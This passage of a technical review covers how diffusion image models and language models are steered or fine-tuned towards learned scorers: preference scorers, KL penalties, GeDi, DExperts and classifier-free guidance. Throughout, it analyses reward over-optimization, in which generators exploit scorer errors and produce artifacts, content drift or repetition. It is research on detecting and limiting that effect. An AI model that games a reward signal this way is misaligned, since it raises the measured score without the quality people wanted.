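Averaging gradients, adjusting the step size and optimizing the starting noise help the sampler raise the rating, but they do not change which images the scorer rates highly. If the scorer overrates some kind of image, a better gradient leads the sampler to such images more reliably. Random alterations do change the ratings, because they replace each one with its average over altered copies of the image. In the earlier example of a rare overrated region, alterations that reduced the excess rating from 2 to 0.5 would raise the takeover weight from 6.9 to 27.6. Errors that persist across the altered copies remain in the average, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

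Even exact gradients through the whole generation process do not solve this problem. Wallace and colleagues found that DOODL, when guided by an aesthetic scorer, was more likely than one-step guidance to warp the content. Vaeth and colleagues used averaged gradients to generate high-resolution faces that their classifier labelled female more than 99% of the time, but some were male faces with slight changes towards what the classifier treats as female features.

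*GOOD* (2025) uses the same property deliberately. It generates examples for detecting out-of-distribution inputs by using TFG with scorers that favour improbable images to which a classifier is sensitive.

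## Exploiting aesthetic and human-preference scorers

Aesthetic and preference scorers learn what people like, whereas a bird classifier learns a matter of fact, such as whether a photograph shows an indigo bunting. An aesthetic predictor rates an image without using the prompt. The common LAION predictor is a small network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and estimates the score out of ten that people would give the image. Preference scorers also use the prompt, and they learn from people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

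Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, use a classic model of such choices, Thurstone's. Each picture has a fixed rating r, and a person's impression of it is r plus a random error with standard deviation s. The probability that picture a beats picture b is then

P(a beats b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (s·√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.1, a picture rated 0.1 higher wins 76% of the time, and one rated 0.3 higher wins 98% of the time. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

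The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the choices determine neither a zero nor a maximum rating. A classifier's log-probability cannot exceed 0. The probability of winning is also bounded, but guidance and fine-tuning usually use the rating r itself, which is not. Some scorers do have a mathematical maximum. PickScore, for example, is based on the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image, which cannot exceed 1. But *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 0.21 for Stable Diffusion XL and only 0.24 after an extensive search for high-scoring images, so the maximum is too far away to matter in practice. These ratings behave more like the earlier linear example than the log-sigmoid one.

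PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward all adapt CLIP or a similar network, while newer scorers such as HPSv3 start from a vision-language model. Across four test sets, Liu and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the image people preferred in 65% of pairs, PickScore in 69%, HPS v2 in 70% and HPSv3 in 75%, where chance is 50%. Their own noise-aware scorer, DiNa-LRM, was trained on about 800,000 pairs with diffusion noise added and reached 71%. All of these figures are for images that had not been optimized against the scorer.

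### Gradients during sampling

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) tested three training-free guidance methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the aesthetic predictor and PickScore as targets. For the most part, these methods raised the target score too little, though their images stayed varied and still got good ratings from other scorers.

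Exploitation appeared in a stronger sampler, a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which the scorer's gradient also guides each particle. Applying the gradient at full weight from the first step left ImageReward low even with 32 particles. Raising the weight gradually produced both a high aesthetic score and a high ImageReward with only four or eight particles. It also produced fewer off-distribution samples. The slower of the two fixed schedules takes 90 steps to reach full weight and is at 43% after 45. The benefit of a gradual start fits the earlier evidence on rating one-step clean estimates, which are least reliable at high noise.

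The GLIDE experiment is still the clearest case involving human judgements. People preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, although CLIP guidance could reach higher CLIP scores. CLIP measured caption match rather than taste, but the failure is similar because guidance could raise the score without producing the images people preferred.

### Optimizing the starting noise

Optimizing the starting noise, as DOODL does, can produce adversarial images even though the generator still makes every picture. An exact deterministic sampler can be run backwards from almost any image, including an adversarial one, to a starting noise that reproduces it. Typical starting noise protects against this, but optimization can make the noise atypical.

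Choosing the best of many samples limits how often a scorer's errors can affect the result, but gradient ascent on the noise does not. If a kind of image makes up a millionth of the prior, it will appear in a batch of 200 random samples at most 0.02% of the time, so it can't be chosen more often than that, however much the scorer overrates it.

Ye, Duan and colleagues report that gradient methods often raise the rating through imperceptible high-frequency features, which leads to visible artifacts and collapsed textures. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) similarly argues that methods that work directly on pixels or on the compressed image tend to raise the score through meaningless noise patterns.

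This is compatible with another result from Ye, Duan and colleagues, who predict, and confirm on Stable Diffusion XL, that fine patterns in the starting noise affect the image less than coarse ones. If the effect falls with the square root of the frequency, a pattern 16 times finer still has a quarter of the effect. Fine patterns are also far more numerous, and a gradient, unlike a random search, can coordinate thousands of their weak effects so that they all raise the rating, as in the earlier weighted-sum example.

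The proposed remedy, Spectral Evolution Search, uses no gradients. It splits the noise into coarse and fine parts, freezes the fine parts, and searches over the coarse parts, which make up 1/256 of the values. In each round it generates images from random candidates, keeps the best-rated ones and draws new candidates near them. With 200 rated images per prompt, the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion XL rose from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of 200 random samples. Searching only the fine parts reached 5.84.

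These figures show that the search works, but they can't show that it avoids exploitation, because each run reports the same rating that it optimized. Freezing the fine parts prevents one kind of exploitation, but the search can still change layout and overall colour, which is enough to exploit the preference for vivid colours that HPS v2 appears to have learned. There is also less numerical evidence of damage from noise optimization than from fine-tuning. For instance, Wallace and colleagues found by visual inspection that DOODL warped the content under an aesthetic scorer.

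### Fine-tuning the generator

Fine-tuning changes the generator's parameters so that it produces highly rated images without further steering. Some methods pass the scorer's gradient back through the sampling steps. Others use reinforcement learning, which generates images, rates them, and makes the steps that led to the better ones more probable. In both cases, the network gradually stops representing the prior it had learned.

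In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text-to-image model on CLIP alone and tracked three other scorers. ICT mainly measures agreement with the text, while HPS and HP predict human preference. The table gives changes relative to the original model.

| Training steps | CLIP (target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
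| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Over the last hundred steps, the target score rose by less than one percentage point, while HP fell by more than three. These changes are small, but the scorers also rate ordinary images within a narrow range.

Kim and colleagues found a larger gap in a test that allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor. SEIKO, an existing method, learned a substitute scorer from the predictor's scores and fine-tuned the generator on it with a KL penalty. DAS, the method Kim and colleagues developed, used the gradual particle sampler and left the generator unchanged.

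| Method | Aesthetic (target) | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Perceptual distance between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

The target ratings are almost equal, but the ImageReward scores differ by more than 1.5 points. The fine-tuned generator also distorted the requested animals and produced less varied images.

Long training against a scorer produces recognizable patterns in the images. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score well on DiNa-LRM, the held-out PickScore at first rose with the DiNa-LRM score, then stalled or fell. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people the prompt had not mentioned, and it drifted towards animation when the prompt did not ask for a photograph. This happened even though DiNa-LRM had been trained on noisy inputs.

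In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report that images converged on a few styles, colours and templates under preference scorers. With GenEval, which checks only for the requested objects and their arrangement, backgrounds became simple or disappeared.

An added person is much more common under the prior than an adversarial texture. Suppose 5% of ordinary samples for a landscape prompt include a person and the scorer overrates them by 2. By the earlier formula, samples with a person make up most of the tilted distribution once w exceeds ln(19)/2, or about 1.5. For a pattern with a prior probability of one in a million and the same excess rating, w must exceed about 6.9. A preference for something common is therefore easier to exploit, and a prior that keeps images realistic offers little protection, because a landscape with a person in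 it is realistic.

### What a KL penalty changes

The usual defence in fine-tuning is to subtract β·KL(q‖p) from the average rating, where q is the fine-tuned generator's distribution and p is the original prior. Liang and colleagues found that this penalty makes the rating rise more slowly, but that exploitation looked much the same with and without it once runs reached similar ratings. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how quickly exploitation develops.

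Theory supports this in an idealized case. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of each output at a rate equal to its rating minus the current average. After time t, the distribution is exactly p(x)·exp(t·r(x)) up to a constant, so training without a penalty passes through the tilted distributions in order, with t as the weight. With the penalty, each output's rating is reduced by β·log(q(x)/p(x)). The distribution is still a tilted one, but its weight now obeys

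dw/dt = 1 − β·w, so w(t) = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β

Both runs follow the same path at different speeds. If they have the same average rating, they have the same distribution and exploit the scorer equally. However, the penalty also ends the path at w = 1/β.

| Training time | w, no penalty | w, β = 0.1 | w, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
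| Limit | none | 10 | 5 |

In the earlier example, the overrated region takes over at w = 6.9. A penalty with β = 0.1 delays this from time 6.9 to 11.7, while β = 0.2 prevents it and keeps the region's share at or below 2%. The penalty therefore mainly delays the takeover when it is too weak to stop training before the threshold. *DeRaDiff* notes that a weak penalty permits exploitation, while a strong one limits the intended improvement. Its method lets users change the effective strength during sampling, without training a new model for each value.

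Real training need not follow this path, because many distributions can have the same average rating. Take the standard normal prior with r(x) = x. The tilted distribution with average rating 1 has a standard deviation of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.5 from the prior. A collapsed generator with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same average rating but a divergence of 2.3. At equal ratings, a penalty that works as intended should therefore favour the more varied generator. Liang and colleagues' comparison is visual, and a few example images may not reveal such a difference in variety.

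Kim and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to AlignProp, which fine-tunes with the scorer's gradient, barely reduced exploitation, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding. But SEIKO and DAS had nearly equal aesthetic ratings and very different ImageReward scores, so methods with similar ratings can damage samples to different degrees. Kim and colleagues blame the form of the KL objective, which lets a generator settle on a few peaks of the target distribution. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) gives the same reason and adds that the scorer's gradients are brittle. It proposes searching for varied, highly rated samples first and then training the generator to reproduce them.

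The objective's unique maximizer is the full tilted distribution, so the objective alone does not force this collapse. A generator loses peaks when it cannot represent that distribution or when training fails to reach it. The penalty therefore fails in practice partly because of training, which a better algorithm could improve, but no algorithm can make the penalty correct the scorer's mistakes.

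### Several scorers at once

Adding a second scorer can help because the two scorers' errors may differ. If one overrates a rare pattern by 2 and the other underrates it by 1, their average overrates it by only 0.5, which makes the takeover weight four times as high as with the first scorer alone. Averaging does not remove errors that both scorers share, and scorers built on CLIP and trained on similar choices probably share many.

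Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval alone and on an equal mix of GenEval, CLIP and HPS v2.1. The GenEval score reached 0.976 when trained alone and 0.924 in the mix, while the HPS v2.1 score reached 0.364 alone and 0.313 in the mix. In their examples, adding HPS to GenEval restored backgrounds and made compositions more natural. They report that with enough training, the model still ended up exploiting the scorers. Mixed training also raises each score more slowly, so some of the improvement may come from delaying exploitation, which is their criticism of the KL penalty.

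Ba and colleagues argue that no choice of mixing weights removes the problem, because the highest rating a good picture can get varies by prompt. They attribute exploitation to a loss of the form C − r(x), where the constant C is the same for every prompt. But the value of C doesn't affect training, since a constant disappears from the gradient. Their underlying concern is still sound, because this loss keeps favoring higher ratings after a prompt's pictures have reached the highest rating they can get without exploiting the scorer.

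Their method gives each prompt its own targets. It generates candidates with the original model and keeps those that no other candidate matches or beats on every rating. Training then pulls the weaker images' ratings towards those of the kept candidates, and so stops at ratings that ordinary samples have already reached. A separate vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse, removes the scorer responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. The method may then search for higher targets with the remaining scorers.

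People preferred Ba and colleagues' images in almost 80% of comparisons. But only 48% of images improved on two ratings at once, and 17% on all four. Averaging over images can hide these conflicts between ratings, so they recommend counting the images that improve on several ratings at once.

Ba and colleagues keep a scorer if it predicts human choices well. CLIP predicted the human choice in 60% of pairs and HPS in 73%, while ICT and HP reached about 88%. Accuracy is a reasonable way to rank scorers, but optimization can still exploit an accurate one, because overrating a few rare images hardly lowers its accuracy.

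### Held-out scorers and early stopping

A held-out scorer rates the results but is not used in training. If its rating falls while the target score rises, as HP's did under CLIP training, something has gone wrong. A rise in both ratings is weaker evidence of success, because the two scorers may share a bias, as the two CLIP models in the GLIDE experiment seemed to. For example, two scorers that both give higher ratings to vivid colours would both rate oversaturated images highly.

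Held-out ratings are most useful for deciding when to stop training. In Ba and colleagues' CLIP experiment, stopping at step 200 would have kept 47% of the final gain in the target rating while HPS and HP fell by less than 0.1%. In the idealized training above, stopping at time t is the same as choosing the weight w = t, so early stopping selects from the same tilted distributions as a KL penalty but doesn't need a second copy of the generator for comparison. Like a KL penalty, it preserves little improvement when exploitation begins very early in training, as Liang and colleagues saw with GenEval.

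### Relative ratings

Group-relative methods such as GRPO replace the raw rating with a comparison. They generate several pictures for one prompt, subtract the group's average rating and usually divide by its standard deviation. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it doesn't limit how high training can push the ratings. With that division, a group whose ratings differ by a hundredth of a point influences training as strongly as one whose ratings differ by a whole point, even if the small differences are only scorer error. Liu and colleagues were using a variant of this method, with groups of 18 pictures, when the added people and animated style appeared.

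The rating can be capped by comparing each picture with a fixed reference picture. The rating is then the logarithm of the predicted probability that the picture beats the reference, so it cannot exceed 0. If ordinary good pictures already usually win, a pattern that the scorer overrates can gain little over them, and a rare one needs a very large guidance weight to dominate the samples, as in the earlier calculation for a classifier. Guidance toward real improvements also weakens, so the reference has to become stronger as the generator does. This protection follows from the formula, but an experiment would still have to show how well it works on a real generator.

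### Sampling from the tilted distribution

DAS avoids fine-tuning's loss of variety by sampling directly from p(x)·exp(w·r(x)). *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists it among methods that steer a frozen model towards this target. Like the earlier particle methods, DAS is exact only as the number of particles approaches infinity, but raising the weight gradually makes it usable with few particles.

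Kim and colleagues also optimized the aesthetic and CLIP scores together. For a prompt for classic cars, people and a dog, DAS consistently included the dog as long as the aesthetic score had less than 90% of the combined weight, while the fine-tuned generators sometimes left it out.

The title's claim of no over-optimization is still too strong. Above the takeover weight, even an exact sampler will return images that the scorer overrates. DAS did well at the weights that Kim and colleagues chose, but they judged its images with other learned scorers and visual examples, so the results do not show that people would agree. DAS also needs a gradient and several particles for every image, whereas fine-tuning a generator takes extra computation only once.

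### When the standard is taste

Ba and colleagues define exploitation as a rise in the rating when people find the images worse or see undesirable patterns in them. Collapsed textures clearly count, because nobody wants them. So does a person added to an empty landscape, because the image departs from the prompt whether or not it is attractive.

The drift towards animation is harder to classify. Suppose 60% of people prefer an illustration for some prompt and 40% prefer a photograph. In the logistic version of the choice model, the illustration's rating is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the prior produces both equally often, the tilted distribution at w = 10 is 98% illustrations. The ratings reflect people's preferences correctly, and most people would accept each picture, but the minority almost never gets what it wants. Korbak and colleagues' point about perfect ratings applies here.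 The problem comes from the weight and from using choices between two pictures to decide what a whole collection should contain.

People can check a preference scorer's predictions, because the difference between two pictures' scores predicts how often raters will prefer one to the other. Researchers can show new raters the optimized picture next to the original. If the scorer predicts a 98% win rate and the raters choose the optimized picture only 55% of the time, most of the predicted advantage is false. A 98% win rate would mean that the scorer predicted their taste correctly. The test has to use optimized pictures, and its result still depends on the raters' own tastes. To detect a loss of variety, raters would also have to compare whole sets of pictures.

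## Strong attribute guidance in text generation

Most language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives probabilities. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. To steer the text towards an attribute, such as a positive tone, it can multiply each token's probability by a discriminator's rating of the text that would result:

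p_w(token | text so far) ∝ p(token | text so far)·p(attribute | text so far, token)^w

This method applies the same tilted distribution to one token at a time. It needs no gradient because the program can compare the candidate tokens directly.

Suppose three tokens have model probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, and the discriminator gives the resulting texts attribute probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.99.

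| w | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 44.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 61.2% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 7.7% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The rare token becomes the most likely token at w = ln(399)/ln(0.99/0.6), or about 12. If the three tokens keep the same probabilities at later steps, the program then writes the rare token repeatedly. The probability that it appears ten times in a row is 83% at w = 20, while the probability of even two in a row is only 0.04% at w = 5.

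A discriminator that rates the whole text can dampen this repetition. Once the text is clearly positive, the discriminator may give a neutral continuation a 0.99 probability of being positive. Another positive word can then raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/0.99, which at w = 12 favours it over a neutral word by at most 13%. A scorer that rewards each attribute word regardless of how many came before has no such limit. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) tested a scorer of this kind, which added a constant to the logits of a list of topic words at every step. It often just repeated the listed words, and people rated its fluency at 2.50 out of 5.

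### PPLM: gradients on hidden states

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers GPT-2 by changing the activations it stores for earlier tokens and uses to predict the next one. Before each prediction, PPLM moves these activations along the gradient of the attribute's log-probability, usually in 3 to 10 small steps. The guidance strength is set by the step size rather than by an exponent w.

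For sentiment, the discriminator has to rate the next token before the program has chosen it, so PPLM gives it an average over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This average may not match any real token, just as the blurry one-step estimate of an image may not match any real image. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the average is biased.

The stored numbers can also take values that no real text would produce, which makes adversarial gradients possible. Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked updates quickly lead to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". To guard against this, they penalise the KL divergence between the changed and original next-token distributions, and they draw each token from a distribution proportional to p̃^γ·p^(1−γ), where p̃ is the changed distribution, p is the original one and γ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

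The table compares single samples with and without these updates. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model. A perplexity of 40 is equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Task | Guidance | Attribute present, human judgement | Perplexity | Human fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Off | 11.1% | 39.9 | 3.60 |
| Topic | On | 46.9% | 43.6 | 3.39 |
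| Sentiment | Off | 19.3% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| Sentiment | On | 39.6% | 41.8 | 2.79 |

In the sentiment test, people noticed a clear loss of fluency that perplexity did not reflect. Generating several guided texts, discarding the repetitive ones, and keeping the one with the best attribute rating raised sentiment accuracy to 73.7% and fluency to 3.29.

### GeDi and FUDGE: reweighting the candidates

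An ordinary discriminator would have to run once for every token in the vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided this by using a smaller language model that can write with the attribute or with its opposite. Each mode gives probabilities for all next tokens at once. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two modes give a text, and both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

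p(attribute | text) = p₊(text) / (p₊(text) + p₋(text))

The ratio also cancels biases that both modes share. A model trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" extra probability in both modes, so the ratio doesn't push every text towards films. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 seconds for PPLM.

GeDi's exponents look very large partly because Krause and colleagues first raise the text's probabilities under the desired and undesired attributes to the power α/t, where t is the length of the text and α is a learned scale. With α = 1, a text of 20 tokens and a discriminator that gives the desired attribute a 50% probability, a token ten times as likely under the desired attribute as under the undesired one gains a factor of about 5 over a neutral token at an exponent of 30, and about 7,700 at 160. Dividing by the length also keeps the discriminator from becoming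 more certain as evidence accumulates, so it may keep rewarding attribute words in a text that already has many.

Yang and Klein instead trained a discriminator to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. Their method, FUDGE, trains on every prefix of each training text, labeled with the finished text's label. This lets the program prepare for the attribute. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme would fall on the tenth syllable.

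FUDGE keeps the guidance weight w at 1, because a larger exponent would depart from Bayes' rule. In the topic control task, people judged 74–78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic and rated their fluency between 4.16 and 4.30. In a direct comparison, PPLM scored 45% and 4.05. These results show that guidance can work well at w = 1, but they provide no evidence about larger weights.

### DExperts: expert minus anti-expert

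Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on text with the attribute and another on text with its opposite. The program adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

p_α(token) ∝ p(token)·[p₊(token) / p₋(token)]^α

The ratio is proportional to the odds of the attribute, which, unlike a probability, have no upper limit. In the three-token example, the odds are 1, 1.5 and 99, so the rare token becomes the most likely at α = 1.4 instead of w = 12. DExperts prevents this by first discarding the main model's unlikely tokens. The usual setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, which removes the rare token before the experts can raise its probability.

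Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive text, starting from prompts that led to positive and negative continuations about equally often.

| Method | Strength | Positive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unguided | – | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | step size 0.20 | 52.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | exponent 30 | 86.0% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | α = 3.2 | 94.5% | 45.8 |

PPLM's high average perplexity came from occasional texts with extreme values. The comparison may be unfair to PPLM, because it required too much computation to search for good sentiment settings. DExperts lost fluency smoothly as α rose to 3.4. Liu, Sap and colleagues stopped at 3.2 because sentiment improved less and less for each further loss of fluency. For reducing toxicity they used α = 2. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.527 to 0.314, while perplexity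 rose only from 25.5 to 32.4, and human raters found the texts as fluent as unguided ones.

### Attribute collapse

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, compared several methods on sentiment using GPT-2 medium and report a much sharper decline. Fluency dropped rapidly beyond a critical strength, an effect they call attribute collapse.

| Method | Strength | Accuracy | Perplexity | Human fluency (1–5) |
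|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | step size 0.03 | 69.1% | 34.9 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | exponent 160 | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | α = 2.4 | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | exponent 140 | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 |

One negative text generated with DExperts repeated variations on "waste of time" until it ended. Some GeDi texts on other topics ended in rows of exclamation marks. The high accuracy did not reflect this degradation, because a sentiment classifier labels a string of insults as negative.

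Differences in set-up may explain why Liu, Sap and colleagues saw a smooth decline. They generated at most 20 tokens, sampling each from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Zhong and colleagues generated 50 tokens, sampling each from the 200 most likely. Repetition has more time to develop in longer texts, and a looser cutoff lets in rarer words.

Zhong and colleagues blame the degradation on discriminators that weight attribute words too heavily relative to ordinary ones. In their example, the text so far is "The painting". The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" a probability of 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The attribute probabilities are then 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of". Air-Decoding replaces each model probability p with −1/ln p before comparing the two models, which changes the attribute probabilities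 to 0.667 and 0.46. With an exponent of 10, the discriminator then weights "good" 40 times as heavily as "of", instead of 7,000 times.

For these two words, the change is equivalent to dividing the exponent by 2.4. That can't fully explain the good fluency at an exponent of 140, where even the reduced preference would overwhelm the language model at the first token. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why the method works. At high strength, they found that about 10% of the output's top 200 tokens were also in the top 200 of both the language model and the discriminator, compared with 1% without the change. Variety still declined with strength, as the share of distinct three-token sequences fell from 0.844 at an exponent of 10 to 0.785 at 140.

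### Rating unfinished text

A discriminator trained only on whole texts has to rate fragments during generation. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model fitted to preferences between whole texts may give unfinished ones any rating. For example, it could fit its training data perfectly while rating every fragment 0, in which case guidance would have no effect until the last token. Even a sensible reward model can penalize a text for being unfinished. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a response may get a low score merely because it stops in the middle of a word.

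Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on the openings of texts, assuming that each opening of a preferred text is better than the equally long opening of the rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the model's ratings then reflect how likely each opening is to lead to the preferred text. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) similarly trains its reward model to predict the finished text's rating from every opening.

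These methods are the counterpart of training an image classifier on noisy inputs. An unfinished text and a noisy image can both lead to many finished outputs, and the scorer has to predict what those outputs will be like. The parallel is only partial, because the beginning of a film review is ordinary text and often reveals the reviewer's opinion, whereas a very noisy image looks nothing like a photograph. Another difference is that reweighting tokens compares a limited list of candidates, so it cannot coordinate thousands of tiny changes as an image gradient can. PPLM is closer to the image case because it follows gradients through continuous numbers.

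Large weights cause the same averaging error as in diffusion, even if the discriminator predicts perfectly. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely. After the first, the finished text is equally likely to have an attribute probability of 0.9 or 0.1. After the second, the attribute probability is always 0.5. Both tokens average 0.5, so they remain equally likely under token-level guidance at every w. Under the tilted distribution over finished texts, the first token would have a 74% probability at w = 3, by the earlier calculation for two clean images.

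*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) rates an opening by its best possible completion instead of the average over completions. This matches the tilted distribution in the limit of very large weights, where the best completion dominates. At moderate weights the ratings are too high, because an opening gets a high rating even if the model would almost never write its best completion.

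### Classifier-free guidance for language models

A language model can also act as its own discriminator. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, run it once with the prompt and once without, and combine the two:

p_w(token) ∝ p(token | prompt, text so far)^w · p(token | text so far)^(1−w)

Unlike an image model, an ordinary language model needs no special training for guidance, because the program can leave out the prompt. With a guidance weight of w = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

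The best weight was usually far below those for images. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 350 million parameters gave these results at a low sampling temperature:

| w | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Sanchez and colleagues found that mild guidance slightly improved success on the first attempt, but any guidance reduced the number of problems solved within 100 attempts. Some problems that had a small chance of being solved without guidance had no chance with it. On arithmetic problems, large guidance weights produced more answers in the right format but fewer correct answers.

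Guidance worked at larger weights in a chatbot. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted an edited instruction, such as one to write a sad response, with the chatbot's default instruction. At w = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and it was just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at w = 4.

One reason for these low limits may be that the ratio of two token probabilities can be very large. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of a sensible token from 0.4 to 0.5 and that of a rare token from 0.00001 to 0.001. The rare token becomes more likely than the sensible one once w exceeds about 2.4. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens that have a low probability with the prompt, however large their ratio. This departs from the formula's probabilistic interpretation but worked well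 in practice. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that CFG is not widely used for text generation with large language models, and uses the same contrast in reinforcement learning instead.

### Contrastive decoding and its cutoff

*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) compares a strong language model, the expert, with a weaker one, the amateur, much as autoguidance does for images. It looks for the text with the highest total of

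log p_expert(token) − log p_amateur(token)

Autoguidance would score a token by w·log p_expert + (1 − w)·log p_amateur. Dividing this score by w does not change the tokens' ranking, and as w grows the result approaches the contrastive formula, log p_expert − log p_amateur. Contrastive decoding therefore corresponds to an infinite guidance weight. On its own, the formula could pick tokens to which the expert assigns very low probability, if the amateur assigns them even lower probability.

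A plausibility cutoff prevents this. As *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) writes it out, a token is eligible only if

p_expert(token) ≥ α·max p_expert

where the maximum is over all tokens. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05. The cutoff is strict when the expert is confident and lenient when many continuations are reasonable.

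Such a cutoff works at any weight, but it checks only one token at a time. In the three-token example, it removes the rare token, but a large w then selects the second token almost every time, so variety still disappears. The cutoff also depends on each token's probability given the text so far. Once guidance has produced several repetitions, the language model may assign another one enough probability to pass.

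### Diffusion language models

Some language models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over multiple steps, often several at a time. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the usual form of CFG for these models, which compares predictions made with the prompt to predictions made with masks in its place. The survey's weights equal w − 1. According to the survey, guidance makes text more diverse by suppressing generic answers that would fit any prompt. Variety for a single prompt need not increase, however. In Sanchez and colleagues' tests of ordinary language models, CFG lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7.

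Guidance can also change how fast the sampler fills in text. In some of these models, the network sets a rate at which each masked position turns into each token, and the guided rate is the conditional rate to the power w times the unconditional rate to the power 1 − w. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 given the prompt and 0.5 each without it. At w = 3, the total guided rate is 0.9³/0.5² + 0.1³/0.5², or about 2.9, times the ordinary total. At w = 8, it is 55 times the ordinary total. The sampler then fills many positions almost at once, before it can take their neighbours into account.

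*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) identifies a flaw in existing discrete guidance that makes the process hard to simulate, and corrects it by normalising the columns of the rate matrix. In the two-token example, normalising restores the ordinary total rate, so the weight affects which token appears but not how soon. This removes a cause of damage that does not occur in ordinary token-by-token generation, but a large weight can still favour a rare token.

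The comparison prediction is another possible weakness. *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025) argues that a fixed, fully masked input is a poor baseline because the model's certainty changes from position to position as the text develops. Guidance with an external classifier is harder because the classifier cannot rate every combination of tokens in a block. Four positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 already allow about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. *CtrlDiff* (2025) trains its classifier on partly noised text, like a noise-aware image scorer, and avoids rating every combination by treating the positions within a block as independent. It can therefore miss repetition or contradiction between them.

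### Repetition without a scorer

Language models can also get stuck in loops without a scorer, often when the program always picks the most likely next token or searches for the most probable text. After a phrase has occurred a few times, the model tends to assign a high probability to repeating it. If each token of the phrase has a probability of 0.6, a program that always picks the most likely token never leaves the loop, while random sampling has a 99.4% chance of leaving it within ten tokens.

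Yang and Klein fine-tuned a model on text generated by GPT-2 and found that the model produced repetitive text. They suspect that it amplified the repetitiveness already present in its training text.

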